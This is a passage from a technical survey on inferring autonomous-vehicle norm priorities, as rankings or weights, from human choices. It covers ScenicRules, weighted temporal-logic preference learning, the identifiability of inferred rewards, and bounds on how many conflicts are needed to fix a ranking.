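1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users
2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother even when no one is in immediate danger
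4. social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures against risks that may arise later

This ranking agreed with 80.9% of the labels without any training on them, 2.5 percentage points more than Helou and colleagues' rulebook with its decision tree. When the designers tuned the rules' numerical parameters, such as clearance thresholds, accuracy rose to 81.8%. They split the training and test data as Helou and colleagues did, so this figure can be fairly compared with the random forest's 82.3%. Even before tuning, the ranking wasn't entirely independent of the data, because some of its rules come from Helou and colleagues, who had already published what the data suggested about those rules.

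Improving the rules in a ranking closed most of the accuracy gap between it and the most accurate flexible model. *ScenicRules* attributes much of the remaining error to disagreement among people, citing the median annotator's 84% agreement with the labels. But a model could exceed 84%, because each label rests on about 24 votes, so one annotator's quirks mostly cancel out, and half of the annotators did better than the median. Even the random forest was less accurate than 61% of annotators on the pairs they had judged.

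Disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on pairs where the vote was nearly even, since the label could easily have gone the other way. But more than two-fifths of the errors made by Helou and colleagues' rulebook are on pairs where over 80% of annotators chose the same drive. *ScenicRules* doesn't break down its errors by level of agreement, so it's unclear whether its better rules fixed these.

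### A separate ranking for each scenario

*ScenicRules* then tests whether people rank the groups differently in different situations. It keeps the safety-critical rules on top and, for each scenario, searches for the order of the other four groups that best agrees with the labels. The algorithm starts from the default order, tries swapping every pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement, and repeats until no swap helps.

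The algorithm needed at most two rounds and reached 85.97% accuracy, the same as trying every order. A version that swaps only neighboring groups reached 85.08%. Matching exhaustive search is a weak test of the algorithm, because four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways.

The designers conclude that people's preferences depend on context. That is plausible, but the higher accuracy is poor evidence for it. They describe held-out pairs for the parameter tuning but not for this experiment. The default order is one of the 24 candidates, so choosing the best order on the same pairs used to measure its accuracy can never lower the score. The default order scores 80.97% on the full dataset, so the gain is about 84 pairs, or 0.9 per scenario.

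Luck could account for much of that. If one alternative order in each scenario reversed the verdict on three pairs, and each reversal was equally likely to be right or wrong, keeping the better of the two orders would gain 0.75 pairs per scenario on average. Treating the reversals as equally likely to be right or wrong overstates the effect of luck, because the default order is usually right and a random reversal would more often do harm. But considering only one alternative understates it, because the algorithm has 23 to choose from.

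The roughly 18 pairs in a scenario also provide less evidence than 18 independent comparisons would, because they come from about six drives, which the labels put in a single order. A better test would tune the ranking on some drives and check it on pairs of others. Even a ranking that passed this test would be of little use to a car in a new situation, where nobody has compared any drives yet. The car would need information about which features of the situation determine the ranking, as in the conditional rankings of the previous section.

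### Who caused the violation

One of the tuned rankings, for a scenario in which several pedestrians come close to the car, suggests what such a feature might be. The default ranking favors evasive maneuvers, such as changing lanes, because they leave more room. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the algorithm moved social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules.

*ScenicRules* suggests that annotators cared about who was responsible. The pedestrians had walked up to the car, so the small gap was not the car's fault. Swapping two groups in the ranking represents this crudely, because the car would then also hold its course when it was the one closing the gap. A more accurate approach would be to have separate clearance rules for gaps the car causes and gaps others cause, and to rank them separately. Censi and colleagues' rulebook did this for collisions.

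Annotators didn't explain their choices, so the votes don't establish that responsibility was the reason. They may have disliked the abrupt maneuver, or thought the gap was wide enough, as in Helou and colleagues' example of a car that changes lanes to avoid a pedestrian off the road. Two clips with the same final gap, one where the pedestrian moves toward the car and one where the car moves toward the pedestrian, could separate these explanations. It would also help if future annotators commented on each choice, as Helou and colleagues recommend.

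### Changing a rule's definition

*ScenicRules* also changed the definitions of some rules while keeping the ranking fixed. For each new definition, it counted how many of the ranking's 1,682 verdicts changed and how often a different rule became the deciding one.

| New definition | Accuracy | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original definitions) | 80.97% | – | – |
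| Clearance: add up all violations instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side: only the car's center must be on it, instead of the whole car | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The first change concerns whether people judge a violation by its worst moment or by its total. The two measures almost always agree in this dataset, so the labels provide little evidence of which one people use.

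Sorting vehicles by heading changed the deciding rule in 15% of pairs but the verdict in only 1.4%. Many of these rule changes may be mostly a matter of labeling. On a bend, a nearby car might count as "in front" under one definition and "on the left" under the other, so a different clearance rule decides the pair even though the gap is the same. Still, explanations of the annotators' choices based on the ranking would change in 251 cases, and accuracy differs too little between the two definitions to show which explanations are right.

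Under the third change, a car with two wheels over the center line no longer breaks the rule. Accuracy fell by two points, so annotators do seem to mind when a car partly crosses the line. But in Helou and colleagues' example, all 14 annotators accepted a partial crossing when the alternative was to come far too close to another vehicle.

The two-point drop is also larger than the difference between the expert ranking and the learned weights in the first study. In this dataset, the definition of a rule can affect accuracy as much as the choice between ranking rules and weighting them.

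### Learning preferences without learning to break rules

A car that learns from people's choices may learn to break rules. Some drivers prefer rolling through a stop sign to stopping completely, for instance. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use weighted signal temporal logic to rule this out. As before, requirements joined by "and" get the lowest of their weighted scores. A requirement that must "always" hold likewise gets its lowest weighted score over time:

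$$r(G\,\varphi)=\min_t\;w_t\,r(\varphi,t)$$

Each moment can have its own weight, so the learner can infer that someone cares more about the last few meters before a crosswalk than about the approach.

The learner searches for weights that score the preferred drive above the rejected one in as many pairs as possible. Again, only relative weights matter, so searching between 0 and 1 is enough. Karagulle and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best one. Gradient descent did slightly worse in the stop-sign scenario and was too slow for the other.

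No choice of weights can rank an unlawful drive above a lawful one, so if someone prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, the learner counts that preference as an error.

Karagulle and colleagues had to treat a full stop as a special case, because the condition that the speed $v$ equals zero has a robustness of $\min(v,-v)$, which is never above zero. With that condition, every proper stop would score zero or less, and no choice of weights would rank one above another. They replaced it with a signal that is plus infinity if the car has stopped as required and minus infinity if it hasn't, so the rest of the formula determines the score among proper stops.

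The researchers ran a pilot study with two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each, eight people aged 25 to 35 compared 50 pairs of simulated drives, all of which obeyed the rules. The researchers learned separate weights for each person from 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, repeating this over ten random splits. They compared the method with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both of these models used general features of the motion instead of the formula's structure.

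They also checked how often each method preferred a lawful drive to an unlawful one, using the stop-sign answers of a single participant.

| Method | Accuracy, stop sign | Accuracy, pedestrian | Prefers lawful drive | Same, after training on unlawful drives too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted signal temporal logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

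The guarantee did not reduce accuracy in this small group. The other methods, which lacked it, did worse than chance at telling lawful from unlawful drives until they were given examples of both. They had learned a person's preferences among lawful drives and applied them to drives where lawfulness should have come first. The temporal-logic method's perfect score follows from its construction, so it is not an empirical finding.

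The study provides little evidence about which rules take priority in a conflict, because every drive that participants judged obeyed all the rules. Applying the learned weights to a conflict would even be a mistake. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, points out that whether a larger or a smaller weight makes a requirement decisive depends on the formula. The effect of a weight's size also reverses between lawful and unlawful drives.

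Suppose clearance has a weight of 1 and progress a weight of 3. If a drive satisfies both with a margin of 0.5, the weighted scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The total is the minimum, 0.5, so only clearance affects it. If a drive violates both by 0.5, the scores are −0.5 and −1.5, and only progress affects the total. Someone whose choices among lawful drives depend mostly on clearance would therefore get a low weight for it, which would make clearance count for less than progress when the two conflict.

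Participants in the pilot found 50 comparisons tiring, so in the second study an algorithm chose each question based on the previous answers. Participants experienced two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking maneuver, in a driving simulator. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers in a later validation. The validation figure rose to 86% when the researchers counted only high-confidence results.

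Karagulle and colleagues prefer comparisons to demonstrations because surveys have found that people often want an automated car to drive differently from the way they drive. Judgments of clips are therefore limited evidence of drivers' own priorities. A person who crosses the line to pass a cyclist may still judge it more reasonable for an automated car to wait.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved how preferences are learned more than they have improved the evidence about people. Karagulle and colleagues' 2025 method, which they also applied to Formula 1, learned a preferred route for a robot from five comparisons of simulated paths. Reversing one answer changed the route. The researchers present this as responsiveness to small changes in preference, but it also means one careless answer could change the robot's behavior.

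*A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* addresses a problem like the zero reward problem in inverse reinforcement learning. A learner trained only on good drives can give them all the highest score with a formula that is always true, such as "the car is speeding or it is not", so the researchers add penalties to prevent such solutions. Comparisons between drives help because a formula that scores two drives equally can't explain why a person rejected one.

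*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to learn which trips passengers prefer without asking them. The method assumes that a passenger prefers the trip with the higher average score on a measure of emotion, and uses the logistic choice model to update the weights of three costs that add up over the trip. Because a trip that ends early in a crash has little time to accumulate costs, the researchers scale its costs up to the length of a normal trip. The emotional responses in the experiments come from simulated passengers with fixed preferences, so the results can show whether the method recovers preferences that the researchers built in, but not which preferences real passengers have.

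## Which priorities can behavior never settle?

Some priorities remain undetermined no matter how many choices an observer records. A weight or ranking is identifiable if enough behavior of the kind observed would rule out every alternative. Identifiability depends on the options the demonstrator faced and on the observer's assumptions about how she chooses.

### The cone of consistent weights

Suppose the driver behind the cyclist makes no errors and always minimizes her weighted violations. If she picks option $a$ over option $b$, the weighted total for $a$ can't be larger than the total for $b$:

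$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[v_i(b)-v_i(a)\bigr]\ge 0$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is the violation score of option $a$ on norm $i$. Each choice gives one linear inequality on the weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to such inequalities when choices are noiseless. A single demonstration gives many inequalities because the demonstrator passed over many alternatives.

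If we consider only the progress norm and the line norm, the driver's two choices limit the ratio of their weights, $w_P/w_L$. She waits half a minute rather than spend four seconds over the line, so $0.5\,w_P\le 4\,w_L$ and the ratio is at most 8. She crosses for four seconds rather than wait a minute and a half, so the ratio is at least 2.67. On a graph with $w_L$ along the bottom and $w_P$ up the side, the weights that fit both choices form a wedge between the lines through the origin with slopes 2.67 and 8. The invented weights from the start, 2 for progress and 0.5 for the line, lie inside it with a ratio of 4, but 3 and 0.5 fit just as well. Watching the same two choices again doesn't narrow the wedge, but observing a choice nearer to her point of indifference does. For example, if she waits 54 seconds rather than cross, the upper limit falls to 4.44.

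She also crosses the line for four seconds rather than pass 0.8 meters too close, so the clearance weight $w_C$ is at least five times $w_L$. The consistent weights now form a three-sided cone with its tip at the origin. Requiring the weights to add up to one leaves a triangular slice of the cone. At its corners, the weights for line, progress and clearance are in the ratios 1 : 2.67 : 5, 1 : 8 : 5 and 0 : 0 : 1. The last corner puts all the weight on clearance, which is possible because she has never broken that norm, so her behavior sets no upper limit on its weight relative to the others. If she once passes ten centimeters too close to avoid a minute's delay, $w_C$ can be at most ten times $w_P$, which cuts off that corner and leaves a four-sided slice.

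The GridWorld regimes were intervals of this kind, which is why Kasenberg and Scheutz could recover the right regime without the right weights.

Noise can fix what noiseless choices leave open. Suppose the driver follows the logistic choice model with $\beta=1$ and faces two options at a time. She prefers crossing to the longer delay 73% of the time, crossing to passing close 88% of the time, and the half-minute delay to crossing 73% of the time. In this model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in weighted cost, so the three percentages give three equations:

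$$1.5\,w_P-4\,w_L=1,\qquad 0.8\,w_C-4\,w_L=2,\qquad 4\,w_L-0.5\,w_P=1$$

Their only solution is $w_P=2$, $w_L=0.5$ and $w_C=5$, the weights that produced the choices. If $\beta$ is unknown, the ratios are still exact.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards. Comparisons reveal how far apart two options are only if they are noisy; otherwise they reveal just which option is better. They warn that the result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. The form matters little in this example, since an observer who wrongly assumed normally distributed noise would get a clearance-to-line ratio of 9.8 instead of 10. The error grows for choices the driver almost always makes the same way, because the curves for the two kinds of noise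 differ most there.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

If a norm never conflicts with another in the data, any weight for it fits the observed behavior. On wide roads, for example, the driver can always leave 1.5 meters, so no option breaks the clearance norm. Any weight also fits if every option breaks the norm equally. If the driver lives on a gravel road, every trip breaks a norm against driving on gravel by the same amount, so we can't infer that norm's weight from her choice of route.

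Even unlimited data from the same roads can't rule out some wrong weights. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment allows differences between behaviors that the first can't produce, some wrong weights fit everything anyone could observe in the first. Their example uses two small grids with the same white and gray cells in different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behavior in the more informative grid also fits it in the less informative one, but some rewards fit only in the less informative grid. A learner trained there could therefore fail in the more informative grid.

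The weights are also ambiguous when the driver always breaks two norms together. Suppose one norm forbids crossing the center line and another forbids driving in the oncoming lane. On an ordinary two-way road, she breaks both for the same length of time, so her choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0, 0.25 and 0.25, or 0 and 0.5 all predict the same behavior. To separate them, an observer needs a road where she can break one norm without breaking the other, such as a one-way street with a solid line between its lanes.

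The unit of a violation score doesn't matter, because the weight can be rescaled to match, but behavior can leave unclear how the score should grow with the size of the violation. Suppose a designer squares the missing clearance. A gap that is 0.8 meters too small then scores 0.64, and a weight of 6.25 gives the same penalty of 4 as before. If every close pass in the data is 0.8 meters too close, both versions fit perfectly, even though at 0.4 meters the original penalty is 2 and the squared version's is 1. The driving clips could not settle a similar question, whether to score clearance by its worst moment or by its total, because the choice almost never changed the verdict.

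Forced choices also make equal, unranked and unobserved pairs look alike. Suppose the driver has to cross the line or arrive late, and she crosses. She may rank progress higher, but she would also have had to choose if she considered the two violations equally bad or had no view about how they compare. A learner that must output a complete ranking will order the pair even if it has never observed her facing it. If she alternates when the situation recurs, a strict preference becomes less likely, though noise can also make people alternate. To tell equal from unranked, the observer can improve one option slightly, for example by making the crossing a second shorter. Someone who found the options exactly equal should then choose to cross, while someone with no view on how lateness compares with crossing would probably remain undecided.

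Hidden limits on the driver's options are a worse problem, because they shift the cone to the wrong weights instead of leaving it wide. Suppose a truck outside the camera's view blocks the oncoming lane, and she passes 0.8 meters too close rather than wait three minutes. An observer who thinks she could have crossed into that lane for four seconds concludes that $w_C$ is at most five times $w_L$. Her earlier crossing showed that it is at least five times $w_L$, so the observer infers a ratio of exactly 5, when the true ratio is 10. The same error follows if the lane was free and she didn't notice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

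### Rankings and weights on finite data

Any finite list of choices that fits a lexicographic ranking also fits some set of weights. To prove this, number the norms from 1 at the top to $N$ at the bottom. For each choice, let $d_i$ be how much more the rejected option violates norm $i$ than the chosen one does. The ranking explains a choice if the first nonzero $d_i$ is positive. Over all the choices, let $m$ be the smallest size of any nonzero $d_i$ and $M$ the largest. Then give norm $i$ the weight

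$$w_i=K^{N-i},\qquad K=1+\frac{M}{m}$$

If norm $i$ decides a choice, it contributes at least $mK^{N-i}$ to the chosen option's advantage. The norms below it can take away at most

$$M\left(K^{N-i-1}+\dots+K+1\right)=M\,\frac{K^{N-i}-1}{K-1}=m\left(K^{N-i}-1\right)$$

The chosen option therefore wins by at least $m$, and the weights reproduce every choice. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses the same idea, and so does *ScenicRules* with its powers of two.

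Suppose a driver ranks clearance first, then progress, then not crossing the line. She crosses the line for four seconds rather than wait a minute and a half, and crosses it rather than pass 0.8 meters too close. She also waits a minute and a half rather than pass that close. Here $m$ is 0.8 and $M$ is 4, so $K$ is 6 and the weights are 36, 6 and 1. These weights explain all three choices as well as the ranking does.

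Weights can fit choices that no ranking of norms fits, even when a driver either keeps or breaks each norm. Suppose a driver would rather cross the line than pass close, and would rather be late than pass close, but would pass close rather than both cross the line and be late. Weights of 3 for clearance and 2 for each of the other norms fit all three choices. No ranking does, because the first two choices put clearance above both other norms, and a driver with that ranking would cross the line and be late to avoid passing close.

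The proof also requires a finite list of choices. Otherwise $m$ could be zero or $M$ infinite, and fixed weights would fail as they did for unbounded violation scores. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, avoid this problem by changing the weights as their planner runs, so that each lower priority counts less and less relative to the one above it.

An observer can test for a strict ranking by setting a tiny violation of the higher norm against a large violation of the lower one. With weights of 36 for clearance and 6 for progress, the driver would pass one centimeter too close (a penalty of 0.36) rather than wait five minutes (a penalty of 30). With a strict ranking, she would wait. Passing would therefore refute the ranking, but waiting would not refute weights, since clearance could have at least 500 times the weight of progress. No finite number of choices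 that fit a ranking can rule out weights, because with a large enough ratio the two models predict the same driving in every situation that could occur on a real road.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

So far we have assumed that the driver chooses the option with the lowest weighted cost, perhaps with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy and contains all her biases and mistakes. They assume the observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$ but knows it perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

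Even this knowledge doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Watching the driver in more environments can't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in them.

In other sciences, a preference for simple explanations helps researchers choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. We can apply this measure to the following explanations of why the driver crosses the line.

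| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with ordinary human biases | To make progress and give the cyclist room, more than to stay behind the line |
| Takes no account of what she wants | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does |
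| The exact reverse of the sensible planner | Delays and near misses |

A program for the sensible explanation can compute her policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few extra lines turn that policy into the second, third or fourth explanation, so none of them can be much longer than the sensible one. The last explanation adds only two minus signs. Preferring short programs therefore gives no good reason to choose the sensible explanation.

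Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, and people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and sometimes within one person. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture, but the argument doesn't need it, since simplicity is already useless if the explanations are nearly equal in length. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity useful, since versions of the absurd explanations run almost as fast as the policy itself.

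Norm learners exclude some of these explanations by design. Requiring weights to add up to one excludes a driver who wants nothing, and requiring them to be non-negative excludes a driver who wants near misses, unless a listed norm favors near misses. Armstrong and Mindermann call such constraints normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people want or how well they plan that nobody can derive from observations alone. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

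Less bizarre alternative explanations also satisfy these constraints. For example, a driver who leaves little clearance may not care much about it, or she may overestimate the gap. A car that learns from her should copy the gap if she doesn't mind it, but widen it if she misjudged it.

One reply is to model human planning more accurately. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people discount the future exponentially, while a large body of behavioral research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then levels off. They report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the model of the demonstrator was wrong, and smaller errors when it was more accurate. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step from learning the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

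Another reply is to use evidence besides behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. The two aims are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether it calls when the cards favor it or when Bob's behavior suggests that it will lose. Even then, a reader has to know that the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human, someone would first have to work out what the corresponding brain signals represent.

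A simpler test is to ask the driver how wide the gap was. Taking her answer at face value is also an assumption, but a much weaker one than assuming she plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't make inference hopeless. Few people would object to assuming that a driver isn't trying to hit cyclists and failing, so the difficult cases are those where a plausible mistake and a plausible priority explain the same behavior.

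### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues explain that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The three-sided cone from the start of this section illustrates how to check this. Suppose a concrete barrier replaces the center line, so the driver can only wait or pass 0.8 meters too close, a choice she has never faced. The difference in cost between the two options is linear in the weights, so comparing the options along the cone's three edges is enough.

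| Weights (line : progress : clearance) | Wait half a minute | Wait one minute | Pass 0.8 meters too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2.67 : 5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 1 : 8 : 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

On every edge, waiting half a minute is at least as good as passing close, so the data settle that case, but not a one-minute delay. A learner that happened to pick weights near the second edge would pass close to the cyclist rather than wait a minute, even though it predicted behavior on the old road perfectly.

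For general rewards, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate exactly how much freedom remains. They assume a demonstrator with logistic noise and let the reward $f$ take any value for each state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknowns. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one, so $n$ unknowns remain free. Every reward that fits has the form

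$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of noise and $v$ can be any function of the state. In effect, the observer can move a reward or penalty earlier or later without changing behavior. Leaving discounting aside, a driver who minds pulling out behaves like one who minds pulling back in, because overtaking normally involves both. If the road became one-way halfway through the maneuver, the first driver would already have incurred her penalty and the second could avoid hers.

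Cao and colleagues also show that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or in many cases with two discount rates, determines that reward up to a constant. An observer who knew the two vacuum robots' discount rates could therefore use the difference in their behavior as evidence about the weights they share. A short list of norms leaves much less freedom than a reward for every state and action, but the problem returns if the list contains separate norms for pulling out and pulling back in.

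Even a small change of environment can change an action's expected penalty if the penalty depends on what happens afterward. Suppose pulling out makes an oncoming car brake 1% of the time, and the driver behaves as if pulling out had an expected penalty of 1. She may assign a penalty of 1 to every pull-out, or 100 to each one that makes another car brake. On a busier road where the chance of that is 10%, the expected penalty is still 1 in the first case but 10 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on an action's outcome, many sources of data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever outcome probabilities change.

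Varying the environment is the best remedy for this sort of ambiguity. Larian and colleagues tested a method that chooses which environments and which feedback to show a learner. In simulated grids, the learner made no serious mistakes in layouts it had never seen, but it still made some when given the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments. However, the method needs a teacher who already knows the true reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments instead. It first tries each one in turn, then picks those where, by its current estimate, it has the most to learn. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The main guarantees assume that the expert plans optimally apart from a known amount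 of noise, so this approach doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

If nobody can vary the environment, the designer has to decide what the demonstrations leave open. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets. To get a single reward to transfer, the designer has to choose a normalization, a convention that picks one reward from all those that fit the demonstrations. If the track has no cyclists, a convention that sets weights to zero when they aren't needed to fit the demonstrations would produce a car that passes cyclists at any distance. A high default weight for clearance would be safer, but the designer would have to justify it on grounds other than the demonstrations.

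## How many conflicts are needed to fix a ranking?

Suppose a driver always follows a strict ranking of 14 norms, the number of rules in Helou and colleagues' rulebook. Suppose also that every conflict is between exactly two norms, so each choice shows which one the driver ranks higher. The number of conflicts an observer needs then depends mainly on whether the observer can choose which conflicts the driver faces.

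### Conflicts between two norms

Fourteen norms have 14!, or about 87 billion, possible orders. In the worst case, a question with two possible answers rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so the observer needs at least $\log_2(14!)\approx 36.3$ answers, which rounds up to 37. The observer can come close to this minimum by adding norms to the ranking one at a time, comparing each new norm with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Placing the last norm takes at most four questions, and the whole ranking takes at most 41.

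Checking a ranking takes fewer conflicts than finding it. If the observer already suspects the right order, the 13 conflicts between neighbors in the ranking are enough to confirm it, because the order of every other pair follows from them. All 13 are needed, since swapping two neighbors changes only the outcome of the conflict between those two norms.

An observer who can only watch has to wait for those 13 conflicts to occur. If each of the 91 pairs is equally likely to come up next, the first neighboring pair takes seven conflicts on average, but the last one missing takes 91. The expected total is

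$$91\left(\frac{1}{13}+\frac{1}{12}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)=91\,H_{13}\approx 289$$

where $H_{13}$ is the 13th harmonic number. For a 95% chance of having seen all 13 pairs, the observer needs about 500 conflicts.

The table gives the same counts for the seven groups and 19 rules of *ScenicRules*, and for the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues thought a self-driving car would need.

| Norms | Pairs | Chosen questions, theoretical minimum | Chosen questions, simple method | Checking a known ranking | Random pairs, on average |
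|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 14 | 6 | 51 |
| 14 | 91 | 37 | 41 | 13 | 289 |
| 19 | 171 | 57 | 64 | 18 | 598 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,246 | 1,345 | 199 | about 117,000 |

The last column is optimistic for real roads, where some pairs of norms hardly ever conflict.

### Allowing for errors

Now suppose each answer independently has a 16% chance of being wrong. This figure, which is only illustrative, is how often the median annotator in Helou and colleagues' study disagreed with the labels. Those disagreements include both lapses and real differences of opinion.

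The observer can repeat each conflict $m$ times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong})\le e^{-2m(0.5-0.16)^2}=e^{-0.2312\,m}$$

To be 95% confident in the whole ranking, the observer needs the error probabilities for the 13 neighboring pairs to add up to at most 5%. This requires $13\,e^{-0.2312\,m}\le 0.05$, so each pair needs $m = 25$ repeats, for a total of 325 answers. The bound overestimates the error probabilities, and with exact binomial probabilities, 11 repeats per pair, or 143 answers, are enough. Finding the ranking from scratch takes more answers, because the observer could get any of the 41 questions wrong. By the same bound, each question needs 30 repeats, for a total of 1,230 answers.

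The error rate matters much more than the number of norms. Checking a ranking of 200 norms takes 36 repeats per pair instead of 25, but with an error rate of 40%, it takes 279 even with 14 norms. Some real conflicts may be close enough to produce that error rate, since the majority on some pairs of driving clips was 60% or less. Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent, and a driver who always overestimates the gap to a cyclist will make the same mistake every time.

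### Conflicts between sets of norms

Real choices often involve more than two norms. *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory* (Riggle, 2009) works out what such choices reveal. In Optimality Theory, a linguistic theory, a language ranks its constraints on how words may sound. Speakers choose among possible forms lexicographically, as a driver with a strict ranking chooses among her options.

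A norm is "spared" if the chosen option violates it less than the rejected one, and "broken" if the chosen option violates it more. The choice shows that the highest-ranked spared norm outranks every broken norm. It doesn't show which spared norm that is, or anything about norms that both options violate equally.

Suppose the driver behind the cyclist squeezes past with a wheel over the line rather than wait. She breaks clearance (C) and the line norm (L) to spare progress (P), so P outranks both, and only a third of the possible orders of the three norms fit. If she waits instead, C or L outranks P, but the observer can't tell which, and two-thirds of the orders fit. In general, when someone spares $s$ norms and breaks $b$, a share $s/(s+b)$ of the possible orders fits, because the highest-ranked of these norms must be one they spared.

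Observing a choice between breaking two norms and breaking two others rules out half of the possible rankings, just as a choice between two single norms does, but it doesn't settle the order of any pair. If all rankings were equally likely beforehand, each norm that was kept now has a 75% chance of outranking any given norm that was broken.

*ScenicRules* describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interprets this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But if driving through the puddle also risked a skid, the maneuver shows only that comfort or safety ranks above staying on the correct side. Most people would already expect safety to rank higher, so the maneuver would be weak evidence about comfort.

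Several ambiguous choices can together fix part of a ranking. In an example with the same structure as one of Riggle's, let S be a norm against speeding. The driver breaks S to spare P and C, breaks P to spare C and L, and breaks L to spare P and S. No single choice shows which of two norms ranks higher, but together they put C at the top, because she has broken each of the others. Only four of the 24 possible orders fit all three choices.

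The lower norms are the hardest to place this way. A choice can fix the order of two neighbors only if they favor different options and the options tie on every higher norm. Suppose two options have an independent 1/4 chance of differing on each of the 14 norms, and each difference is equally likely to favor either option. About one choice in 32 then fixes the order of the top two norms, but only about one in 1,000 fixes the order of the bottom two. Similarly, the lowest priorities of Hüyük and colleagues' simulated agent were too rarely decisive to learn.

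### Predicting choices without the full ranking

An observer may be satisfied with a ranking that predicts most choices. In learning theory, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much data this takes. For rankings, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of conflicts for which every combination of choices fits some ranking.

Riggle proves that the VC dimension is at most $n-1$ for $n$ norms, even when conflicts involve several norms at once. For conflicts between two norms, the bound holds because no set of $n$ pairs can allow every combination of answers, as *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) points out. Any $n$ pairs drawn from $n$ norms contain a loop, such as C and P, P and L, L and C, and no ranking can place each norm above the next all the way around the loop. Schmitt and Martignon found a dimension of exactly $n$ when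 the learner must also work out whether each cue counts for or against an option, whereas a learner of norms already knows that a violation counts against an option.

Riggle combines this result with a general bound by Blumer and colleagues. With a VC dimension of $d$, any learner whose ranking fits all its training data will, except with probability $\delta$, mispredict fewer than a share $\epsilon$ of new choices after

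$$m=\left\lceil\frac{4}{\epsilon}\left(d\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)\right\rceil$$

training choices. For 14 norms, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this gives 2,638.

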